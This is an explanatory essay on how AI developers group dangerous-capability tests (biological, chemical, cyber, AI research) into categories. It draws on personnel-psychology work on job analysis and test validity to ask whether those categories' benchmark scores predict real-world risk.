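# Dividing dangerous AI capabilities into categories whose test scores predict real-world risk

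## What capability tests are for and how their categories are drawn now

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have run their own. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets evaluators compare models. Evaluators sort the tests under headings such as biology, cyberattack and AI research, and read the scores under each heading together as signs of a single capability. A category is a group of tasks treated this way.

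Test results become hard to interpret when a model scores well. Suppose a new model answers questions on laboratory virology better than most virologists do. Its developer must decide whether the model would help someone build a weapon, but the score isn't enough to tell, because a person with good answers still has to obtain materials, do the physical work and avoid arrest. It is similarly unclear whether a model that scores well on hacking puzzles would help someone attack real networks.

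When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. Better test results meant that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg then looked at eight companies' biology testing. The most common tests were publicly described benchmarks, on which models soon score close to the maximum, and Ho and Berg thought it was unclear what those scores imply about real risk.

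Cyberattack followed in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Less than four weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

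Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If every route to a harm requires a particular skill and the model plainly lacks it, the model cannot supply that skill to anyone. A high score shows only that the model has one of the things an attacker would need. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European rules, acknowledges this limit. It says that the evaluations measure proxies and that some can help to rule out a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that the model has reached it. As models improve, low scores become rare, and developers have to work out what high scores mean.

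### Categories drawn from kinds of harm

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer expects a model to pose severe risk without added safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' policies, most of which contain such thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Each threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help.

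The lists of categories overlap but do not match. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and machine-learning research together with misalignment, which is the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, novel kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattack.

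OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two sets of categories. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The list it uses for its legal duties covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with self-improvement as one of several sources of loss of control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly places the assessment of machine-learning research under loss of control. OpenAI's lists may change again, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

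The companies justify these choices mainly by the harm a capability could cause. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for such a path. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five conditions for tracking a capability: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Only "measurable" concerns testing, and a company can satisfy it by having a test for the risk, even if that test disagrees with others. Anthropic does give a measurement reason for one choice. It is concerned about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as in AI, but for now it tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess, which is not evidence that the tasks inside a category belong together.

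In two revisions of its thresholds, Anthropic (2026) also cited no finding about how test scores relate to one another. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels and added a CBRN threshold for moderately resourced state programmes, to clarify which capabilities called for stronger safeguards. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat model more closely.

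There is a good argument for categories of this sort, because the people who build safeguards need to know which harm they are guarding against. A filter that blocks requests about pathogens does little to stop someone breaking into a power company's systems. But a category that is useful for organising safeguards may be a poor unit of measurement. CBRN covers four technologies, and OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly for the biological and chemical ones, since outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Even within one technology, helping someone build a weapon and helping someone steal one call for different tests, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Categories also share underlying abilities. Google expects any risk assessment to involve reasoning, tool use and other abilities that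 cut across all its categories.

### Relative and bottleneck assessments

Developers commonly use one of two methods to judge from benchmark scores whether a model has reached a threshold, and these methods rest on different assumptions about what a category is.

A relative assessment compares a new model with an old one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new model is safe too. For this purpose, the Frontier Model Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with broad ability. Its examples include general-knowledge benchmarks and biology benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, which consists of practical research tasks. The method works best far from a threshold, where even a large measurement error would not matter. Near a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark might correspond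 to a large gain in the real activity, or to none. If general benchmarks can stand in for biology benchmarks, as this recommendation suggests, it is unclear what the biology category adds.

A bottleneck assessment starts from the threat model. Domain experts identify the bottleneck, which is the step in a harmful activity where they think most attempts fail. If they think novices fail at laboratory work, evaluators test whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory protocols, often using human experts' performance as the bar. If people using the model remain well below that bar, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. This conclusion depends on the experts having identified the right step. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, experts consider the invention of new biological threats to be the bottleneck, but a model that fails at invention still helps an attacker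 in a way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models that each fail at a different step.

The Forum also describes threat simulation, in which people attempt a long stretch of a harmful activity, or a safe imitation of it, with and without the model. This is the most realistic and most expensive method, and evaluators can use its results to set thresholds for bottleneck tests.

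Bottleneck assessment assumes that a dangerous capability has parts, and that a model can be strong in one part and weak in another. Nobody has established this. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, offered funding for research on whether dangerous capabilities can be broken into meaningful components that evaluators can track separately. It credited this open question to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. If capabilities can be divided this way, a developer could watch the component that currently blocks an attack and worry less about the others. But if models improve at everything together, separate scores for planning an experiment and for troubleshooting it measure the same thing.

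### Correlation and validity

Settling such questions requires terms from psychological testing. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that the paired scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, which is 36% for a correlation of 0.6.

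The criterion is the real-world performance or outcome that the tester wants to predict. Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast the criterion, and researchers usually report it as a correlation. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. According to Open Philanthropy, high scores on a test with construct validity should go with high real-world performance in the domain, and low scores with low performance. A virology quiz that a model can pass by recalling published answers would have poor construct validity as a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Incremental validity is how much a score improves prediction when added to other scores.

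An invented example shows why the last of these matters. Researchers have tested many models and have also measured, for each model, how well novices perform in a laboratory exercise when they use it. A biology benchmark correlates 0.6 with performance in the exercise. So does a general score, averaged over mathematics, coding and reading. Either one alone accounts for 36% of the variation. What the biology benchmark adds depends on how closely it follows the general score:

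- If the two correlate at 0.9, together they account for 38% of the variation, a gain of 2 percentage points.
- If they correlate at 0.5, together they account for 48%, a gain of 12 points.

(When two scores each correlate *r* with the criterion and *s* with each other, the best weighted combination of them accounts for 2*r*²/(1 + *s*) of the criterion's variance.) The benchmark's predictive validity is 0.6 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that figure would think the biology test equally informative in both. But when the overlap is higher, the test adds almost no information to the general score. That case is more likely, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

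### Three requirements for a category

Applied to dangerous capabilities, test theory asks three things of a category:

1. Its tests agree with one another beyond what general ability explains.
2. Its score predicts the criterion better than a general score does.
3. Both facts hold for new models.

Two tests can correlate strongly just because both correlate with general ability. Suppose two biology tests each have a 0.9 correlation with general ability and nothing else in common. They should then correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, so a correlation of 0.81 is no evidence of a distinct biological capability. If the observed correlation is 0.90, general ability doesn't fully explain it. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing the influence of general ability, is then (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47.

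A test can be useful for prediction without meeting this requirement. Employers have long used work-sample tests, which mix real job tasks and may predict job performance without measuring any single ability. But AI evaluators often replace their tests, because models soon reach the top of the scale, and they treat each replacement as a measure of the same capability. That is safe only if the tests in the category agree. Otherwise, changing the benchmark changes what the category means, and a threshold set on the old test has no clear equivalent on the new one.

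Tests in a category must predict real-world risk as well as agree with each other, because tests can agree for irrelevant reasons. Scores on two multiple-choice biology tests may correlate more than general ability explains only because some models handle the multiple-choice format better than others. The two tests would then meet the agreement requirement without helping a developer predict anything about laboratory work.

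A category that fitted last year's models may not fit this year's, because developers keep changing how they train. Heavy training on one kind of task can raise a benchmark score without raising the ability that used to accompany it. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, may need its own assessment even when the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. The Forum acknowledges that benchmark validity is often under-assessed.

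### The missing criterion

Benchmark scores alone can show only whether tests agree with one another. Checking whether a test predicts harm requires observed outcomes to compare with the scores, and for the harms in these frameworks there are hardly any. An employer can check a hiring test by waiting a year and asking supervisors how the new employees are doing. But the harms OpenAI has in mind include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Such incidents are too rare to compare across models, and every developer is trying to prevent them.

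Developers' safeguards also distort the record of real-world harm. Models with the highest scores receive the strongest safeguards, so a dangerous model may have no recorded harms because its developer guarded it well. Employers have a similar problem, since they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

Researchers also cannot stage the harm. Asking volunteers to make a pathogen or attack a hospital network would be illegal and dangerous, so even the most realistic simulations use proxies. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these proxies can overstate the risk, because an experiment that gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and the necessary materials removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. A negative result is also ambiguous, because a small trial can miss a real effect.

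AI research is a partial exception, since a company can observe the activity in its own offices. Google reasons that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into speeding up machine-learning research than it does itself, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside tests. Anthropic's threshold is partly defined by a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. It is hard to tell whether this criterion has been met, because extra staff and computing power also speed up research. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out the AI research threshold it then used required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November the company determined that it had met the current threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of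 progress and on what it expected of future models, and that a day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

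## How job analysis breaks an activity into testable parts

Job analysis is the systematic study of what tasks a job contains and what they require of the person doing them. Psychologists use it mainly for hiring, where they must choose tests for a job too large to test whole, often with no record of results to check the tests against. Brannick, Cadle and Levine (2012) write in *Job Analysis for Knowledge, Skills, Abilities, and Other Characteristics* that it typically yields an understanding of the work and of what people need to do it, along with a formal product such as a job description or a test blueprint. An AI developer could treat a harmful activity as the job and the threat model as a first rough description of it.

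### From a list of tasks to a test plan

The analyst first collects task statements, short sentences that each describe one piece of work, by watching people work, interviewing them and reading their records. Subject matter experts, people who know the job well, then rate how important each task is and how often it comes up. Next they link each task to the knowledge, skills and abilities it needs, often in a matrix. The analyst then groups similar tasks or similar abilities and writes a plan that sets how many questions or exercises each group will get.

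Each stage is an inference that can be wrong even if the list of tasks is accurate. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Industrial, Work and Organizational Psychology* (edited by Anderson, Ones and colleagues, 2001), Sanchez and Levine treat inferring human abilities from tasks and choosing tests for those abilities as separate steps. They also doubt that more detail is always worthwhile. In one study they cite, personnel specialists wrote very similar exams from job descriptions that analysts had produced by different methods.

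The US armed forces used job analysis to build hands-on tests for enlisted jobs. Lauress Wise describes the work in the National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994). For each job, the Army started with up to 700 tasks or fragments of tasks, consolidated them into 150 to 200, and sorted these into six to nine clusters. It then chose one, two or possibly three tasks from each cluster for the test.

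Test developers left out rare and unimportant tasks, tasks that nearly everyone could do, and tasks on which an unsupervised recruit might injure someone or damage equipment. The results therefore generalised best to work that was frequent, fairly important, somewhat difficult and safe. This restriction was tolerable for the Army but is more serious for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the steps too hazardous to test may be the ones that make the activity dangerous.

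Another problem was that the scores, though good enough for ranking soldiers, did not show how many tasks a soldier could complete. Assessors divided most tasks into steps, from three to as many as 30, and marked each step as done correctly or not. One step in changing a tyre, for example, was tightening the nuts before replacing the cover. A soldier's score was the average of the percentages of steps done correctly on each task, so doing well on one task could make up for mistakes on another. Wise points out that very few people would have passed a task if they had needed to get every step right.

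### The units that different methods produce

In a task inventory, workers rate a long list of task statements for one job. The statements are specific and easy to recognise, but they cannot be used to compare jobs, because a nurse's list and an electrician's have almost nothing in common.

In John Flanagan's critical incident technique, published in 1954, the analyst asks observers to recount particular occasions when someone did the work notably well or badly, then sorts these accounts into kinds of behaviour. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, note that the resulting categories are easy to turn into questions for structured interviews and for tests that ask candidates how they would handle a situation. Of the main methods, this one comes closest to a search for bottlenecks, because it looks for the moments that separated success from failure.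 However, it depends on observed attempts, which exist for cyberattacks but hardly at all for biological weapons.

Ernest McCormick wanted descriptions that would fit any job. His Position Analysis Questionnaire replaces task statements with a fixed set of "worker-oriented" elements that describe general kinds of behaviour. Analysts can rate a nurse's job and an electrician's job on the same elements and compare them, but they lose some detail about each. McCormick and his colleagues then linked the elements to profiles of the attributes that workers need. They did this using factor analysis, a family of methods that explain the correlations among many scores by a few underlying variables.

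O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, lists over 20,000 tasks specific to nearly 1,000 occupations. It groups these tasks under about 2,000 detailed work activities, 300 intermediate ones and 41 generalised ones, and has separate lists of 52 abilities, 35 skills and 33 areas of knowledge. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of compiling financial data for quarterly budget reports, which falls under preparing financial documents, which in turn falls under documenting and recording information. That top-level category also includes a nurse's note-taking, but the hierarchy doesn't show whether a test score on the budget task would carry over to the nurse's.

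### How far experts' ratings can be trusted

Weekley, Labrador and colleagues (2019), in *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity*, review a meta-analysis by Dierdorff and Wilson that pooled 299 reliability figures from 49 studies. Raters agreed more about specific tasks than about broad work activities, and jobholders were less reliable than professional analysts. Ratings of the attributes a worker needs tend to be less reliable than ratings of tasks. Jobholders also inflate attribute ratings, perhaps because they are partly describing themselves.

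Agreement among experts does not show that they are right. Weekley and colleagues tested experts' accuracy by comparing their ratings of how important each personality trait was for a job with how well the trait predicted performance. They used 48 hiring studies in 25 organisations, in which 1,533 people had rated the traits and 12,210 employees had taken personality tests and had their performance rated by supervisors. If the experts were accurate, the traits they rated highest should have been the best predictors.

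In three of four job families, traits rated as more important tended to have higher predictive validity. The correlation between rated importance and predictive validity was about 0.5 for retail associates and for retail managers, 0.56 for customer service representatives, and −0.02 for sales professionals. Each figure is based on only 16 to 21 traits, so the uncertainty is large. With 20 traits, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77. Of two earlier studies that made the same kind of comparison, one found no relationship and the other found a positive one in only one of three samples.

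The failure in sales may have occurred because some of the salespeople looked for new customers while others sold more to existing ones, and the value of a sale ranged from $100 to $100,000. When there are several ways to succeed, an average rating may describe none of them well. A threat model that averages over attackers who would take different routes could have the same problem.

Supervisors' ratings had an average correlation with validity of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for jobholders' ratings. The correlation was 0.40 for raters who said they knew the job extremely well and 0.22 for the rest. Neither more years of experience nor deleting extreme ratings improved the results. For a biological weapon, almost nobody has direct knowledge of the whole job, so evaluators have to ask people who know related lawful work. The same difficulty arises when experts estimate the chances of each step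 in an attack.

Test designers also need to know whether an ability separates good performers from bad ones, which an importance rating doesn't measure. Weekley and colleagues mention accountants, for whom experts rated numerical reasoning as important but poor at making this distinction, since nearly everyone hired from the top university programmes already had it. Similarly, an ability could be essential to an attack but useless for telling one AI model from another, if every recent model has it.

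### Estimating validity without outcome data

Many jobs have too few workers for a statistical study of which tests predict performance. Synthetic validation can be used for these jobs. In Michael Balma's 1959 definition, quoted in *Synthetic validity* (Phillips, 2005), an analyst breaks the job into elements, finds how well tests predict performance on each, and combines these results into an estimate for the whole job. The evidence about each element comes from other jobs that contain it.

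There are two main versions, which Johnson, Steel and colleagues (2010), in *Validation Is Like Motor Oil*, call job component validity and the job requirements matrix. In the matrix version, suppose that overall performance is a weighted sum of performance on the components, all measured on a common scale. The validity of a test for the whole job is then

Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / √(ΣΣ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of component *i*, *r*ᵢ is the test's correlation with performance on that component, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between performance on components *i* and *j*. Take a job with two components that correlate 0.3 with each other, and a test that correlates 0.4 with the first and 0.2 with the second. With equal weights, the estimated validity is 0.6/√2.6, or 0.37. If the second component counts three times as much, it falls to 0.29.

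The method assumes that a test predicts a component equally well wherever that component occurs, and that the analyst knows how the components combine. Bartram, Warr and Brown, in *Let's Focus On Two-stage Alignment, Not Just On Overall Performance*, defend the first assumption and doubt the second. Across studies, the correlation between each of eight broad kinds of work behaviour and overall performance ranged from about zero to strongly positive, because employers value different things. They therefore propose validating tests against the components and treating overall performance as a separate question. Even for a single component, a test's validity depends on how performance is measured. When managers rated the same employees in two formats, the validity of one personality questionnaire was 0.38 with the first format and 0.25 with the second.

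The direct evidence that synthetic estimates work is favourable but limited. *Synthetic Validity* (Nei, 2015) summarises two comparisons with conventional studies, one of which reanalysed 40 such studies. Both found the synthetic estimates as accurate as the conventional ones. The summary comes from a company that sells personality tests, and it gives no figures for either comparison. For six safety scales that the company built from its archive by this method, it reports correlations of 0.15 to 0.20 with supervisors' ratings of the matching behaviour, uncorrected for the unreliability of the ratings.

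A third requirement is that different tests predict different components. If every test predicts every component about equally well, there is no point in matching tests to components. Personality traits meet this requirement. Bartram and colleagues, two of whom worked for the test publisher SHL, cite an analysis of 480 correlations between traits and work behaviours. The correlations averaged 0.25 where trait and behaviour matched closely and −0.02 where they had nothing in common.

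Mental abilities do much worse. Hough and Oswald report a 2022 meta-analysis by Nye, Ma and Wee, which found that narrow abilities add some prediction beyond general ability, but that matching the ability to the job's tasks made little difference. In studies of the US military's aptitude battery, general composites of the tests usually predicted about as well as composites designed for a particular job. The psychologist Kevin Murphy has explained that this happens because almost any selection of tests makes a valid battery when all the tests correlate positively with one another and with performance.

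AI benchmark scores tend to rise together, as aptitude test scores do. Even if evaluators have a sensible list of components for a harmful activity and a good test for each, they might find that the tests do not measure the components separately.

### Occupational taxonomies applied to AI

Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, applied this tradition to AI in a proposal for the OECD. They would start with an occupational database such as O*NET and sample one occupation from each of its 23 job families or 16 career clusters. Panels of computer scientists, psychologists and people who do the jobs would then judge AI's abilities against questions from professional licensing exams and against O*NET's more general descriptions. Analysts would compare the judgements made at different levels.

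The comparison matters because of a trade-off between fidelity and generality. An exam question for car mechanics is close to the real job but gives little information about any other. A typical certification exam has about 160 questions, so covering all of O*NET's occupations would take some 160,000 judgements, against 2,560 for a sample of 16 occupations. Judgements about general abilities would apply to many occupations at once, but their implications for any one occupation may be unclear. Dorsey and Oppler don't think anyone can know the right level of generality in advance. Judgements about general activities are enough if they lead to the same conclusions as judgements about specific tasks; otherwise, each occupation needs its own. They add that even consistent judgements would need checking against how AI systems carry out the work.

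The level-of-detail problem applies to dangerous capabilities. "Biology" is too general a category to identify where an attacker would fail, while a test of one laboratory procedure may give no information about performance on the next. Under the proposal, evaluators could at least measure this problem by testing at two levels of detail and checking whether the results agree.

Researchers have since used O*NET to check what AI benchmarks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. It used a language model to assign a sample of more than 10,000 tasks to O*NET's categories, and the model's agreement with human checkers was about 90% on 90 examples. The benchmarks included tasks from 56.5% of the database's work domains and 85.4% of its general work activities. Most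 of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital.

High coverage of this kind is easy to achieve, because one task can count towards several activities. Wang and colleagues therefore call a task relevant if it belongs to a kind of work, and representative if it also has the scope, context and complexity of that work in practice. Of the tasks they examined, 27% needed only one activity. LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for comparing models, covered 19.5% of the activities.

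A second mapping, in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), shows how loose the broad categories can be. It assigns each of 452 benchmarks to an average of almost four of O*NET's 41 generalised activities. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, appears under "Assisting and Caring for Others", alongside tests of health advice. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, have no benchmark. The lack of physical benchmarks matters because many experts expect physical work to be where a novice with an AI model fails.

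### Grouping by step and grouping by ability

Once a matrix links tasks to abilities, an evaluator can group the tests by task or by ability, and the two groupings can give quite different results for the same model. In the invented example below, a harmful activity has five steps, and each step needs two of four abilities. The evaluator has written ten tests, one for each link between a step and an ability. The numbers are a model's scores in per cent.

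| | Recall | Planning | Diagnosing faults | Using tools | Score by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 90 | 80 | | | 85 |
| Step 2 | 90 | | | 90 | 90 |
| Step 3 | | 80 | 30 | | 55 |
| Step 4 | 90 | | 30 | | 60 |
| Step 5 | | | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| **Score by ability** | 90 | 80 | 30 | 90 | |

The model looks good at the first two steps and mediocre at the last three when its scores are grouped by step, but grouping them by ability shows one severe weakness, in diagnosing faults. An evaluator who saw only the step scores might count steps 3, 4 and 5 as three separate barriers to an attack, when improving that one ability would lower all three.

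Averaging all ten tests loses even more information. If each score is a chance of success, every step needs both of its abilities, and successes are independent, then the model, which averages 70% on the tests, has about a 1% chance of completing all five steps. If its score for diagnosing faults then rises from 30% to 80%, the average rises to 85% and the chance of completing the activity to about 19%. The Army had the same scoring problem, with much less at stake. The weighted sum used in synthetic validation also fails here, because strength at one step cannot make up for failure at another.

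Grouping scores by step is sometimes more informative than grouping them by ability. Suppose the model is weak in the subject matter of step 4, so that it scores 20% on both tests there and 90% on the other eight. The problem is obvious when the scores are grouped by step, but grouping them by ability gives an average of 67% for both recall and diagnosing faults, which doesn't show that a single step is responsible.

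Whether to group test items by ability or by step depends on how scores vary across models. If models that diagnose faults well in step 3 also do so in step 5, fault diagnosis is a useful category. If models that do well on one ability in step 3 also do well on the other abilities in that step, the step is a useful category. The armed forces tried both groupings with their hands-on tests. The Army scored soldiers on six clusters of tasks, such as communications and vehicle maintenance, and separately on four kinds of knowledge and two kinds of skill. The Marine Corps sorted steps by type of behaviour. According to Wise, these subscores were interesting but "did not lead to significant findings".

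### Whether human components suit machines

All these methods describe work as people do it, and a machine's abilities need not divide in the same places. People who can explain a difficult procedure can usually do its simple parts too, because they learned those first, but a language model did not learn in that order. Wang and colleagues found that AI agents did best at self-contained mental work and at producing output, and had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. They measure a task's complexity by counting the steps in its workflow. They object to METR's measure, which is how long a person takes to do the task, because that time also reflects human strengths and weaknesses.

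The usual argument for applying job analysis to AI is that an activity has the same steps whoever performs it. If an attack requires a certain material, a person or a machine has to obtain it. Because the steps are shared, researchers can also compare how people and AI agents carry them out, as *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) does with tasks built from O*NET's records. In most threat models for biology, a person still does the physical work with an AI model's advice, so descriptions of human work remain accurate for that person's share.

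Technology changes how people reach a result as well as who does the work, so the reply is only partly sound. Sanchez and Levine cite air traffic controllers, whose tasks were moving from the control tower to computer screens in a darkened room. An AI system might also merge two steps or find a method that avoids one. Evaluators can partly guard against this by defining each step by the result it must produce, and by asking experts which results any method would need. The experts' answers are forecasts, and Sanchez and Levine want researchers to check experts' predictions about future work against what later happens.

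The abilities that job analysis identifies in people may not carry over to language models. For example, "diagnosing faults" may be a single skill in people but several unrelated skills in a model. A panel of experts on human work can't determine whether this is so, because that requires scores from many models on many tests.

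## How well work-sample tests predict job performance

Psychologists have compared hiring tests with job performance in well over a thousand studies. Nobody can do such studies for biological attacks, but the hiring results are relevant to AI evaluators, who also have to choose between testing a general ability and testing a piece of the activity itself.

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished two kinds of test, which they called signs and samples. A sign measures an underlying trait, such as reasoning ability or conscientiousness, that the tester expects to lead to good work. A sample is a piece of the job. For a typist, a vocabulary test is a sign and a typing test is a sample. According to *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991), they advised employers to search an applicant's history for examples of what the job requires, and to set a work sample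 or simulation if they found none. AI evaluators use both kinds of test. A benchmark of general reasoning is a sign of how much a model could help a hacker, while a test in which the model has to break into a practice network is a sample.

In a 1974 review, Asher and Sciarrino suggested several reasons why work-sample tests might predict job performance better. A complex task lets abilities work together in ways that the sum of separate test scores would miss. It also brings out people's working habits. Or it may identify applicants who have done the work before, in which case it measures experience more than aptitude.

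In studies of single jobs, how well work-sample tests predict performance varies widely. In 1972 Campion gave maintenance mechanics four repair and installation tasks and several written tests. Scores on the hands-on tasks correlated with supervisors' ratings of the mechanics' tool use, accuracy and overall ability, but none of the written tests had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. In 1971 Inskeep gave sewing-machine operators three tests modelled on real shirt-making operations, one of them on a production machine geared down to a lower speed. The tests' correlations with the operators' piece-rate earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Smith thinks earnings may have been a poor measure of performance, but the result shows that closely resembling the job doesn't guarantee that a test will predict performance.

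### The estimates from 1998 and 2022

For two decades the standard summary was Schmidt and Hunter (1998), which estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for general mental ability. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reexamined the meta-analyses behind such figures, added newer ones, and reported much lower estimates.

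| Type of test | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Standard deviation between studies | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 to 0.57 |

If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker 68% of the time when the test's validity is 0.54, and 61% of the time when it is 0.33. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

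The last two columns show how much validity varies between settings, after allowing for the chance variation that small studies produce. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, have the highest average validity but also the widest spread. An employer who mainly wants to avoid a useless test might prefer a work sample, whose validity falls below 0.21 in only about a tenth of settings. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests several causes for the spread, including differences between jobs, uneven test quality, and labels that cover several distinct kinds of test. The last is a problem of categories, and researchers made "interview" a more useful category by splitting it into structured interviews, with an average validity of 0.42, and unstructured ones, at 0.19.

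The estimate for general mental ability has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives 0.22, based on studies from this century. Sackett and colleagues, discussing an early version of that work, report that the estimate may have fallen because manufacturing jobs are less common now and employers count teamwork, which depends less on reasoning, as part of good performance.

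Sackett's figure for work samples comes from *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005), which counted a test as a work sample only if applicants performed tasks physically or psychologically similar to those on the job, under standard conditions. Tests that only asked applicants what they would do did not qualify. Across 54 studies, the average observed correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in measuring performance.

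The older figure of 0.54 rested on weaker evidence. It drew on Asher and Sciarrino's review, which counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies in that review also left out the middle third of workers, which exaggerates a correlation by removing the people who are hardest to tell apart. If scores follow a bell curve, this would raise a true correlation of 0.33 to about 0.39. In other studies, the people judging job performance already knew the test scores or had given the test themselves. Roth and colleagues averaged six such results separately and found a correlation of 0.69.

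### What a sample adds to a general test

A work sample could have a validity of 0.33 only because able people do well at most things. Roth and colleagues found that work samples correlated 0.32 with general mental ability, and that adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by 0.06. The same kind of calculation with Sackett's estimates gives a gain of 0.08, from 0.31 to 0.39. If general ability correlates only 0.22 with performance, the gain is 0.13. A work sample therefore predicts better than a general score does, as required, but by a modest margin.

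Tests of job knowledge offer better evidence that subject matter is important. Sackett and colleagues cite Dye and others' 1993 meta-analysis of 164 studies, some of which used tests unrelated to the job, such as a mechanical test for stenographers. The average observed correlation was 0.22 overall and 0.31 across the 59 studies that tested job-specific knowledge. Matching a test to the job made little difference for abilities such as verbal or spatial reasoning, but it seems to matter for knowledge. This supports having separate categories for, say, virology and network security, at least for people, who rarely know both.

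These written tests also predicted job performance slightly better than work samples did, which suggests that a test can predict well without resembling the job. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies covered different jobs and workers.

### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Each validity in the table estimates the correlation an employer would find by testing every applicant and then measuring performance without error. The observed correlations, before any correction, are lower, and they are about the same for work samples (0.26) as for tests of general mental ability (between 0.21 and 0.29 in the four sets of studies that Sackett's team combined).

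The first correction allows for mistakes in measuring performance. Most studies use a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors who rate the same employees typically agree only moderately. If their ratings correlate 0.60, then about 60% of the variation in one supervisor's ratings reflects something both can see, and the rest is peculiar to that supervisor. A hiring test can't predict the second part. The observed correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by the square root of 0.60, and dividing reverses this:

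0.26 / √0.60 = 0.34

Roth and colleagues got 0.33 because some of their studies used objective measures such as output, for which they assumed a higher reliability of 0.80.

The corrected validity depends heavily on the assumed reliability of the performance measure. An observed correlation of 0.26 becomes 0.36 with a reliability of 0.52, which many earlier meta-analyses used, and 0.29 with 0.80 throughout. Lower reliability produces a larger correction, so researchers who measure performance badly can report a higher validity. Murphy (2023), in *Interpreting validity evidence*, also points out that it is often uncertain how performance ratings relate to how effective people are at work.

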